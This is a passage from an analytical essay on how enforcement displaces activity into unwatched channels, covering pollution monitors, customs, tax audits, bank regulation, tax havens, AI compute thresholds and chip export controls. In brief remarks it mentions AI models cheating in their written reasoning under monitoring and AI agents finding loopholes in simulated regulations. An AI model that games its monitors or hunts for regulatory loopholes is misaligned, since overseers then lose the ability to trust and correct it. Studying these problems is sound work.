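Controls can mislead in a different way, because displaced activity can end up in them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* gives an example with three areas that each start with 100 crimes. After an intervention, the treated area has 75, the area next to it has 110 and a distant area has 100. An evaluator who used the adjacent area as the control would assume that crime was rising by 10 everywhere and credit the intervention with preventing 35 crimes. If those 10 crimes had moved from the treated area, the true net reduction was 15, and displacement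 would have made the intervention look more effective than it was.

A good control area has to resemble the treated area, but the most similar places are often the ones that would attract its offenders. Comparisons across time have the same problem. An evaluator of a weekend crackdown might use Mondays and Fridays as the control, but weekend offenders could most easily switch to those days. In Zou's study, the unmonitored days were both the comparison and the most likely destination for any displaced pollution, so complete displacement would have made the gap between monitored and unmonitored days a fifth larger than the fall on monitored days. One solution is to use two comparison areas, a near one to detect displacement and a distant one as the control.

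Nobody can list every substitute. Weisburd and Green judged it impractical to identify all the places Minneapolis offenders might have gone, and methods are harder to list than places. A finding of no displacement usually means only that researchers found none in the channels they checked. An independent measure of total activity avoids this limitation, which is a strong reason to prefer one where it exists.

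### Why it can help to hold a monitor back

Goodhart's law applies to monitors. Once readings lead to penalties, they become a less reliable measure of the activity, because people can improve the readings without reducing it. In Zou's study, the gap appeared around monitors whose readings could put a county in breach of a legal limit, but not around the roughly 800 whose readings couldn't.

Local governments may also turn off pollution monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether monitor shutdowns coincided with pollution alerts. The same local governments issue these alerts based on their own forecasts, so the alerts indicate when officials expected bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, the study found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters that seemed to go offline strategically. When readings are missing on the most polluted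 days, the official average understates pollution.

One way to measure activity in an unwatched channel is to keep a second monitor whose readings never lead to a penalty, ideally without telling the people it covers. The satellite was useful to Zou partly because polluters had little reason to care what it recorded. If the EPA began to penalise counties for what the satellite measured at 10:30 in the morning, factories could move their most polluting work to the afternoon. AI developers who read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating face a similar choice about whether to train the model on what they find.

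An enforcer that doesn't act on what a monitor finds will sometimes see violations and leave them alone, which is easier to accept for minor breaches than for serious harm. A compromise is to use the second monitor only for totals across many people or firms. The totals might eventually lead to stricter rules for everyone, but a firm that contributes one part in a thousand to a total has little to gain from distorting it. This works less well when there are only a few large firms, because each can noticeably change the total.

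## Changing method: customs, company tax and public audits

Official records sometimes cover both the method that enforcement targets and a substitute for it. Researchers can then check whether the goods, money or contracts that left one channel appeared in the other.

### From small shipments to export zones

In 1989 the Philippines was paying private inspectors to check the contents and value of some imports before they left the country of origin, so that customs officers would know how much duty to charge. Shipments with a declared value under $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large orders into small batches or declared a false value below the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, both times without warning.

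Yang used records of individual shipments to study what importers did next. The inspections applied to goods from nine Asian countries, including Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Imports from everywhere else served as the control group.

After the first change, shipments from the inspected countries declared at $2,500 to $5,000 became rarer, and those declared at $500 to $2,500 became more common. After the second change, shipments in the lower range became rarer too. Few importers went below $500, probably because packing and shipping many small batches cost too much. They had a better option in the export processing zones, where approved manufacturers could bring in materials without duty or inspection. An importer with access to a zone could then quietly sell the goods on the domestic market.

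| Share of imports by value | Inspected countries, before → after | Other countries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Declared at $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% → 3.7% | 1.9% → 1.9% |
| Declared under $500 | 0.25% → 0.30% | 0.11% → 0.14% |
| Sent to export zones | 4.9% → 9.1% | 5.2% → 5.7% |

Yang's main estimate is that the reform reduced the targeted method by 1.7% of imports and increased the use of export zones by 2.7%. This displacement rate of about 1.6 would mean that enforcement increased duty avoidance overall. That is possible in Yang's model because export zones were expensive to enter but cheap to use afterwards.

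However, the combined change was a rise of 1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 1.3, so Yang concludes only that the data can't rule out zero change. The data also can't rule out a moderate fall. The increase in the zones has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 4.7 points. If the fall in the targeted method was exactly 1.7 points, the displacement rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.8. Substantial displacement is very likely, but complete displacement is much less certain.

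For a product with an average import volume, a tariff 10 percentage points higher was associated with an extra 1.6% of imports moving to the zones. This suggests that importers were not only trying to avoid the delay of an inspection. If they were, goods with low tariffs should have moved as readily as goods with high ones. Products imported in large volumes also moved more, as expected if switching has a fixed cost. Yang had import volumes only for whole product groups, so the evidence on how individual firms behaved is indirect.

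Some of the displacement may have been legal. A manufacturer that had been evading duty on its raw materials could move its factory into a zone and owe none.

Yang estimates that the reform cost the government a net $36.8 million in 15 months, but only part of that loss came from displacement. The inspectors charged at least $225 per shipment, and the extra inspections cost $28.0 million. The government recovered only about $21.9 million in duty from the targeted method, so it would have lost money even if nobody had switched methods. At the average tariff of 17.8%, a shipment had to be worth about $1,260 for the duty to cover the minimum fee.

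### Checks that cover only one side

A company pays tax on its profit, so it can cheat by understating revenue or overstating costs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began to check revenue systematically. In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose declared revenue was lower than the total reported by their customers, credit card companies, banks and customs. The notices concerned past tax years, so firms could no longer change their actual sales, only what they had reported.

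Only 11% to 19% of the firms filed an amended return, depending on the tax year. Some emails never reached the right person, and the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if it had delivered the notice by hand. The firms that didn't respond kept understating their revenue instead of changing how they evaded tax, presumably because they didn't expect a penalty.

The firms that did amend their returns paid close attention to what the authority knew. When the notice stated the authority's figure, 36% of them declared exactly that amount. Those that raised their declared revenue did so by an average of 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy. The notices for 2008 mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, and firms corrected only 36 cents per dollar. Across all three years, firms also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

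One sample notice lists the firm's declared revenue as $190,500 and the authority's figure as $255,300. Suppose this firm had declared costs of $180,500. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the tax was 21.25% of profit.

| | Original return | Only revenue corrected | Costs raised by 96% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $255,300 |
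| Costs | $180,500 | $180,500 | $242,708 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $74,800 | $12,592 |
| Tax | $2,125 | $15,895 | $2,676 |

The authority finds $64,800 in undeclared revenue but collects only $551 more in tax, rather than $13,770. Nationally, the firms that amended their returns paid about $2 million more. They would have owed about $23 million more if they had matched the authority's revenue figures and changed nothing else.

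The extra costs may have been real. A firm that had kept whole transactions off its books would have real costs to add once it declared the sales. The notified firms had originally declared average costs of about 93 cents per dollar of revenue, so adding 96 cents per extra dollar isn't suspicious in itself. Stronger evidence of false costs is that firms most often adjusted "Other Administrative Costs", a line that is hard to check. The profit margin on the added business was also unrelated to the firm's original margin, and one would expect some relation if firms had just forgotten part of their trade. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake. Since the rest may have been real, 0.96 is best treated as an upper limit on the displacement rate for the firms that responded.

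The authority had reports from other firms about both revenue and costs, but such reports are incomplete, so they only establish a minimum. The authority could use them to catch a firm that declared too little revenue, but not one that declared too much in costs, because the excess could be real purchases that nobody else reported. Checking those purchases would require a full audit, and the authority was trying to avoid that expense.

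Uneven checks can also change the behaviour of people who aren't cheating. Public bodies in Chile can buy through an auction open to any qualified firm or through a direct contract with a supplier they choose. The government wanted more auctions, but *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits led to fewer. An auction involves more steps and leaves more paperwork. The auditors' protocol had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions and 4 to 7 for direct contracts. In practice, auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts and found twice as many infractions.

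Gerardino and colleagues measured the effect of audits using a secret score that helped Chile's national comptroller decide which public bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to face an audit than similar bodies just below it. By one estimate, being above the cutoff reduced the share of new spending that went through auctions by 8.9 percentage points and increased the share that went through direct contracts by 7.7 points, a displacement rate of about 0.87. Total spending didn't change, and the shift also appeared within individual products, so these bodies were mostly buying the same things by a different method.

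Buyers justified more than half of the additional direct contracts by claiming an emergency. This is the easiest justification to abuse, since almost any purchase becomes urgent if the buyer waits long enough. More contracts went to existing, small and local suppliers. Prices also seem to have risen, although the evidence for this is weaker.

Chile had little corruption by international standards, but honest officials have a similar reason to avoid auctions, because they will make fewer mistakes in a shorter procedure. In a survey, 73% of purchasing officers thought the overall consequences of an infraction were at least as bad as losing 5% of the next year's income. The effect on purchasing had roughly halved by the second year, perhaps because officials elsewhere heard about the protocol or were audited themselves.

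### When less of the activity moves

Audits worked much better in Indonesia. Olken (2007) ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Monitoring Corruption*, in 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Before construction began, some villages learned that the government would definitely audit their project. The others faced the usual 4% chance of an audit.

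Once the roads were finished, engineers dug samples from them to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The research team also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. The engineers didn't share their findings with the auditors, so this second check led to no penalties.

Audits reduced missing spending on the roads from 27.7% to 19.2%. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the evidence for an effect was somewhat stronger when Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls. Villages in the audit group also spent more on materials and labour, rather than just keeping tidier accounts, though this increase was not statistically significant.

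Audits also seem to have led officials to give more jobs to their relatives. Overall, about 30% of households had someone who worked for pay on the road. Audits made this 8 percentage points more likely for relatives of village officials and 14 points more likely for relatives of the project's head. The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who had worked on it.

The research network J-PAL describes this as a shift to nepotism. Olken is more cautious, because an official who expects an audit may hire relatives in the hope that they will work harder. If so, other villagers with many social ties should also have got more jobs, since they too have a reputation to protect, but Olken found no clear increase for them. Relatives were also more likely to get skilled jobs, which paid better. These findings make favouritism the more likely explanation, but they don't prove it.

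Even if all the extra hiring of relatives was favouritism, it probably involved little money. About 30% of the people surveyed were related to a village official. If their households became 8 percentage points more likely to get work, their share of the jobs would rise from about 30% to 35%. Unskilled labour accounted for a fifth of road spending, so about 1% of total spending would have moved to relatives, while missing spending fell by 8.5% of the total. This gives a displacement rate of roughly 0.12, even counting the relatives' wages as if they had done no work. Olken finds that the reduction in missing spending was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

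In another experiment in the same villages, Olken's team relied on local people instead of auditors, handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no detectable effect on missing materials, even though materials made up most of the spending. Villagers had a personal interest in getting their wages, while the harm from a thinner layer of gravel was small for each person and spread across everyone.

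Reforms can also reduce the reward for breaking a rule. In 2008 Mozambique abolished tariffs on many South African goods under a trade agreement from the 1990s. Importers had been bribing customs officials to let them evade these tariffs, paying on average only about 7% of the duty they saved. Importers of these goods now had no tariff to evade, but the officials still wanted the income.

*Displacing Corruption* (Sequeira 2012) used reports from clearing agents, the intermediaries whom importers must hire to get goods through customs. The agents recorded bribes at every stage. After the tariff cuts, customs officials began to demand more bribes for reasons other than tariff evasion, such as real or invented problems with paperwork. This isn't displacement in the strict sense, because enforcement didn't rise, but the officials faced much the same choice as someone whose usual method has become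 too risky. The change was bad for importers, because a bribe to evade a tariff saves them money, whereas a bribe to release goods that are already in order is an extra cost.

The size of this shift is unclear. Another version of the working paper, *Displacing corruption*, reports a 60% fall in bribe payments for tariff evasion and a 70% rise in the average bribe per transaction. But *Corruption, Trade Costs, and Gains from Tariff Liberalization* (Sequeira, 2016) reports that the tariff cuts reduced the probability of a bribe by 30% and the average amount by 20%. Those results held after checks for displacement to other products and other stages of the process. The 2016 article is later and follows shipments for longer, so it probably deserves more weight, and if it is right, bribery fell overall.

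Displacement may have been incomplete partly because tariff evasion was unusually easy for officials to sell. An official could estimate from the tariff rate roughly how much an importer would pay to avoid it, and both had a reason to keep quiet. An official who threatened to delay a shipment had to guess what the delay would cost the importer, who had less reason to protect the official.

### Why the rates differ

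The rates below are only loosely comparable, because they measure different things, from the value of imports to shares of public spending.

| Country | From | To | Displacement rate | Checks on the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Small declared values | Export zones | About 1.6, very uncertain | Exempt from inspection |
| Ecuador | Understated revenue | Higher declared costs | Up to 0.96 among firms that responded | Reliable only with a full audit |
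| Chile | Auctions | Direct contracts | About 0.87 | 4 to 7, against 53 for auctions |
| Mozambique | Bribes to evade tariffs | Bribes to avoid delay | Probably below 1 | Victims had less reason to keep quiet |
| Indonesia | Missing road funds | Jobs for relatives | Roughly 0.12 | Auditors didn't check who worked |

Displacement was greatest where the second method was hard to verify, except in Indonesia. Auditors there did not check who got the jobs, yet little of the money seems to have moved into jobs for relatives. Such jobs are a poor substitute for cash, and a village road needs only a limited number of workers. An Ecuadorian firm, by contrast, could add almost any amount to its reported costs. A second method can absorb most of what leaves the first only if it is useful on a large scale as well as hard to check.

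How easily auditors could check a figure affected how Indonesian officials stole. An auditor can check the price of gravel much more easily than the quantity under a road. Olken found that even in villages without the extra audits, reported prices were about right and practically all the missing money came from overstated quantities.

These differences suggest ways to reduce displacement. Carrillo and colleagues expect reports from other firms to become more effective as they cover more transactions, because tax authorities can then concentrate their audits on whatever remains unreported. Their study did not show this, and in Ecuador the reports would have to cover nearly all of a firm's costs before an unmatched cost was good evidence of fraud. US wages are an encouraging case, since most employees declare them accurately because they know the tax authority has the employer's figure. But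 an employee usually has far fewer costs to deduct than a company does, and so has less opportunity to evade tax by overstating them.

A government can also make the second method less useful without collecting more data. It could allow companies to deduct only costs that are easy to verify, or it could tax revenue instead of profit. With a 1% tax on revenue, the firm in the example would owe $2,553 no matter what costs it declared. But a shop with thin margins would owe as much as a very profitable business with the same sales.

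For Chile, Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors check fewer steps in each auction and look harder at the reasons officials give for avoiding auctions. Auditors could use the time saved to find out whether the emergencies officials cite were real.

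## Crossing a legal boundary: banks, tax havens and AI rules

Most rules apply only to certain firms, places or products. A bank must meet capital requirements that don't apply to an investment fund, and a saver's home tax authority may learn nothing about an account abroad. Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a less strict rule applies. It is often legal, which removes one of the main deterrents to switching. An importer who secretly sells duty-free goods from an export zone risks prosecution, but a company that borrows from an unregulated lender doesn't.

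### Goodhart's boundary problem

Charles Goodhart gave the best-known account of why regulation displaces financial activity. *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (Goodhart, 2008) argues that effective regulation tends to penalise firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside, so business moves out. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett, Goodhart and colleagues, 2009) sets out the argument at greater length.

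The argument starts from the premise that a rule with any effect stops firms from doing what they would have chosen, which usually lowers their profits. A capital requirement, for example, makes a bank fund a minimum share of its lending with shareholders' money, which tends to cost more than borrowed money. But some rules raise profits by making customers trust the product more or by keeping competitors out.

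If profits fall inside the boundary, the same business becomes relatively more attractive outside it. Investors move their money there, and regulated firms open offshoots there. Before the 2007 crisis, banks did this with conduits and structured investment vehicles, legally separate entities that kept assets off the banks' books.

In a crisis, money flows back to the protected sector. Trouble usually starts in the unprotected sector, and lenders there rush to move their money out. The firms that lose this funding have to sell assets quickly at low prices, which makes the crisis worse.

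The government may then have to rescue firms it had chosen not to regulate. In the early 1970s, much of Britain's property lending came from "fringe banks" outside the main framework of controls. These banks collapsed with the property market in autumn 1973, and the Bank of England organised a "Lifeboat" to save the better ones. The 1979 Banking Act then extended the regulatory boundary to all banks. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that regulation was only part of what had pushed property lending to the fringe banks, so the shift was not purely regulatory displacement.

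They also point out that highly regulated institutions were central to the 2007–09 crisis, and they reject the popular view that it happened because regulation didn't reach far enough. The offshoots mattered partly because the banks' reputations depended on them, so a bank might feel unable to let one fail even with no legal duty to help.

The argument that effective rules push business across the boundary is hard to refute with any single case. Brunnermeier and colleagues remark that if firms aren't looking for ways around a rule, the rule may just be ineffective, so a defender of the argument can always say this about a case where no business left. A fair test has to show that a rule changed behaviour inside the boundary and then measure how much of the lost business reappeared outside.

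### British banks and foreign branches

*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied banks operating in Britain from 1998 to 2007. The regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank, from 8% to 23%. It based the minimum on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting procedures more than on its recent finances, so a change in the minimum probably wasn't a reaction to a change in lending. The requirements covered British-owned banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks. Branches of foreign banks could lend to the same companies, but their home regulators set their requirements, typically at 8%.

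Raising a bank's minimum requirement by a tenth, for example from 10% to 11%, reduced its lending by about 7%. To find out whether branches replaced this lending, the study compared each branch with the regulated banks that lent to the same industries. When tighter requirements cut those banks' lending by 1%, the branch's lending grew by about 3%.

Branches were much smaller, however. The average regulated bank lent £9.5 billion a quarter and the average branch £0.63 billion. There were 104 regulated banks and 173 branches, so the displacement rate was roughly

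3.0 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

About a third of the lost lending moved to the branches, but this estimate is imprecise. In the version that controls for loan demand, future bad debts, economic growth and inflation, displacement this strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 60% of the lost lending.

Aiyar and colleagues think a third is probably a minimum, because companies could also borrow from foreign banks or sell bonds. They expect those routes to matter less, since lenders rely on local knowledge that is hard to get from abroad unless the borrower is very large. They found no sign that regulated banks took over one another's customers. Early results from a follow-up study suggested that the leak was larger when one banking group owned both a subsidiary and a branch, as one would expect if moving a loan within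 a group costs little.

### Mortgages and private credit

Shadow banks (lenders that aren't banks) nearly doubled their share of new US home loans between 2007 and 2015. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) compared places where banks were more and less exposed to four new regulatory burdens, including higher capital requirements and lawsuits over mortgages. Banks lent less where they were more exposed, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

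Their model attributes about 60% of the growth in shadow banks to regulation and about 30% to technology. The split depends somewhat on the modelling, since a 2017 draft, described in Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, put the figures at up to 55% and 35%.

The 60% is the share of shadow banks' growth that was due to regulation, which is different from the displacement rate, the share of banks' lost lending that moved to shadow banks. Suppose regulation led banks to make 100 fewer loans, while shadow banks made 50 more, 30 of them because of the regulation. Regulation would account for 60% of the shadow banks' growth, but the displacement rate would be 30%. The study's summary doesn't give the displacement rate, though "partially filled" implies that it was below 100%.

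Online lenders were the fastest-growing shadow banks, and they charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders. Their customers seem to have been paying for convenience, so regulation may explain less of their growth. These lenders also relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that support much of the US mortgage market. Business that had left the banks therefore still depended on public support.

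Officials have more recently begun examining private credit, in which investment funds rather than banks lend to companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* argues that the reforms after the 2008 crisis made bank failures less dangerous but left an important boundary problem. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2025 put US and European banks' exposure to non-bank financial firms of all kinds at about $4.5 trillion. That December, the Bank of England began an exercise to test how private credit and private equity firms would respond to a severe shock.

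These assessments are about whether losses outside the boundary could spread to the banks inside. That risk is the later part of Goodhart's argument, and it matters regardless of why the funds grew so large. The assessments contain much less information about how much lending left the banks because of regulation. Private credit might have grown anyway, because funds can offer quick decisions and flexible terms, and investors have wanted higher returns.

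### Deposits in tax havens

In *Border problems*, Goodhart and Lastra (2010) add a second kind of boundary, between states with different laws. Tax havens are the best-studied example.

In 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless they signed treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 that year. Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman studied the effect of the treaties in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (2014), using data on the deposits that each country's residents held in each haven's banks. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits from that country fell by about 11% compared with deposits from countries without a treaty. Little of the money seems to have returned to the depositors' own countries. Most of it moved to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country, so the least cooperative havens gained deposits.

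The displacement rate was therefore high, but the amount displaced was small because about 89% of the deposits stayed where they were. That may be because the treaties were weak. A tax authority generally had to ask about a particular person and explain its suspicions, which is difficult when it doesn't know who has an account. In the earlier model's terms, the treaties made channel A only slightly less attractive, and only the most nervous depositors moved.

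Automatic exchange of information, which began in 2017 under the Common Reporting Standard, was a much stronger measure. Banks in participating countries report foreign customers' accounts every year without being asked. But the standard covered financial assets, not property. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry looked for displacement into property using records of British real estate bought by foreign companies. They found that purchases rose among companies in havens popular with residents of early-adopting countries. They estimate that £16 billion to £19 billion went into British property between 2013 and 2016 in response to the standard. Extrapolating to the world, they suggest that 24% to 27% of the money that left havens because of the standard ended up in property.

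Some of the other three-quarters may have gone into other unreported assets or to the United States, which never joined the standard. An estimate of total evasion is more informative. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, households hold offshore financial wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP, much as they did a decade earlier, but offshore tax evasion has fallen by a factor of about three. If that is right, automatic reporting mainly led people to start paying tax on money they kept offshore. The estimate is uncertain, since nobody observes evasion directly, and it leaves out most property.

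### Thresholds set by training compute

Some AI laws set boundaries based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

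The boundary problem suggests that some developers will train models just below the legal compute threshold, but a powerful model below the threshold isn't proof that this has happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

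AI developers have strong reasons to train more efficiently whether or not a law sets a threshold, so more efficient training isn't displacement. It would be displacement if a developer used less compute than it otherwise would have in order to escape the rule. Anthropic's position makes that explanation unlikely. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, and McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company shrinking its training runs to avoid regulation would have little reason to ask for this.

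The effect on the public is much the same as with displacement, because capable models fall outside the rule. McCandlish cites an incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, which a threshold of 10²⁶ alone had left outside regulation. But closing loopholes doesn't help when no one is evading the rule, so lawmakers have to keep lowering the threshold or use another measure. If, hypothetically, the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about two years of progress.

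More efficient training could also make future displacement easier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. As training becomes cheaper, small unmonitored clusters become more useful. In the earlier model, this lowers the cost of channel B, so milder enforcement in channel A is enough to make people switch. One reply to the post points out that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and its most capable ones may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

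### Release and internal use

Many legal duties apply only once a developer releases a model. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models mostly take effect when a provider places a model on the market. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, though large developers must also summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

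Developers have strong unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that the charts Kaplan published include three internal models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic could therefore have been using it for useful work internally before any duty triggered by release applied to it.

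Whether such duties cause developers to hold models back is a separate question. Developers have always waited between finishing a model and releasing it, if only to test it. To find displacement, a researcher would have to show that the duties lengthened this wait or increased internal use during it. Outsiders don't have the data to do that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see what happens inside AI companies, and describes plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors.

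### Chip export controls

US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China provide much better evidence of displacement. The rules of October 2022 restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded with the A800, a version of its A100 chip for Chinese customers that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Nvidia designed the A800 to avoid the restrictions, so the cause is clear. In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-speed test, which brought the A800 under the controls.

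Other buyers broke the law. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggling. Calculating a displacement rate would also require an estimate of how many chips China would have bought legally without the controls.

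A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives that held data for training an AI model on rented servers there. The controls then mostly governed where chips went rather than who used them remotely, so renting was often legal. Some of this business would have existed without the controls, because companies everywhere rent computers in other countries.

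Companies will probably find ways around future AI rules too, but for now this is a prediction. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all the compute they use, so that an agreement could limit the share spent on making models more capable. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that a basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. A company might record research as work for customers. With stronger auditing, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay at about 6%. Nobody has tested that figure against companies with billions of dollars at stake, or against the AI agents those companies could use to look for loopholes. AI agents have already found loopholes in simulated regulations.

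### What regulators can do, and what it costs

A government can widen the boundary, as Britain did in 1979, but activity can still move outside the new one. Brunnermeier and colleagues say the only ways to avoid a boundary are to regulate every financial firm alike or to regulate none, and they consider both unworkable. Regulating every firm alike might require limits on moving money abroad, and the results of regulating none would be politically unacceptable. Anything in between places burdens on small firms whose failure would do little harm. The rules also become more complex as firms find loopholes and regulators slowly close them.

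Lowering a compute threshold has similar drawbacks, because it covers less capable models along with the dangerous ones. Exempting small developers would help, but it would create another boundary. Regulators could instead base the rule on a developer's total spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A spending threshold would therefore cover Anthropic however efficiently it trained each model, but it would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

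Regulating by function means applying a rule to any kind of institution that carries out a risky activity. Brunnermeier and colleagues would let large hedge funds choose between closer supervision and shrinking until they could fail safely. Most would probably shrink, which is an unusual case of avoidance that serves the regulator's purpose. But officials would have to judge which firms and activities are dangerous, and many small funds making the same bet can do as much damage as one large fund.

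For AI, regulating by function would mean basing rules on what a model can do. This requires a good measure of capability, and any single measure creates new opportunities for displacement. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer near the limit could therefore put more effort into the second stage and still produce a much more capable model. This is a prediction, but it closely matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies for a worker with one measured task and one unmeasured one.

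Coordination between governments addresses the cause of this displacement. Under the Basel III international banking rules, when one country raises its capital requirement in a boom, other countries' regulators apply the increase to their own banks' lending there. Aiyar and colleagues argue that their results support this arrangement, which would have removed much of the foreign branches' advantage. But agreement takes time, and each country that stays out has more to gain as others join. The havens that signed the fewest treaties in 2009 attracted deposits for this reason.

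Finally, a regulator can accept some leakage if the most important institutions become safer. Brunnermeier and colleagues report that British bank regulators were relieved that foreign banks, rather than British ones, had financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London. Under "narrow banking", a more ambitious version, the government protects only banks that hold very safe assets and lets all other financial firms fail. Brunnermeier and colleagues doubt that any government would keep to this, because the other firms could pay higher interest and would soon hold so many voters' savings that politicians would have to rescue them.

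Some people prefer to reduce the incentive to leave by making rules strict only when they are most needed. Capital requirements could rise during a boom and fall afterwards, so that banks wouldn't face a permanent disadvantage. But tightening credit in a boom is very unpopular, and if it prevents a crash, people may conclude that it was never necessary.

Accepting leakage makes the most sense when the people who leave the protected area bear most of the risk themselves. This was roughly true of the foreign banks at Canary Wharf. It is less true of AI, because criminals could use a model from outside the boundary to attack uninvolved people.

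## Crackdowns on crime: when displacement happens and when it does not

Crackdowns on street crime provide the strongest evidence that suppressed activity doesn't always reappear elsewhere. Most street offenders plan far less than a company that can pay lawyers to find a way across a legal boundary.

### Policing hot spots

Hot spots are small places with a lot of crime, such as a street corner or a single block. Police may patrol them more or try to change whatever makes crime recur there, such as poor lighting or a derelict building where dealers hide drugs.

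Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of hot spots policing, 27 of them randomised trials. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed a noteworthy fall in crime. The average effect size was 0.132, which is small by the usual standards of social science. The review's formula for studies with crime counts converts this to about 21% less crime than in comparison places. The randomised trials alone averaged 0.109, or about 18% less crime.

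The review could also estimate the effect on the surrounding area in 40 of the tests. Crime there fell relative to comparison areas in 29 tests and rose in 11. The average effect was 0.086, or about 14% less crime. The rise was statistically significant in only one test, a trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia. Violent street crime fell by 23% in the hot spots, and the patrols reduced the total even after counting the crimes that moved.

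The 14% is probably too high. If the surrounding areas began with as much crime as the hot spots, it would mean that police prevented two crimes nearby for every three in the hot spots, without any extra patrols nearby. The two averages come from different sets of tests, which may explain some of the overestimate. Publication bias may explain more. Journal articles reported an average effect of 0.200 in the hot spots, while reports, theses and working papers averaged only 0.060. A statistical correction for missing studies lowered the overall average from 0.132 to 0.103, but such corrections are unreliable. Braga also discloses that he ran three of the evaluations himself.

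Most of the studies looked only a block or two away, so they would have missed crime that moved further. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), Cody Telep and colleagues reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered areas larger than hot spots. None was a randomised trial. In the 20 studies with suitable data, crime fell significantly in the targeted areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

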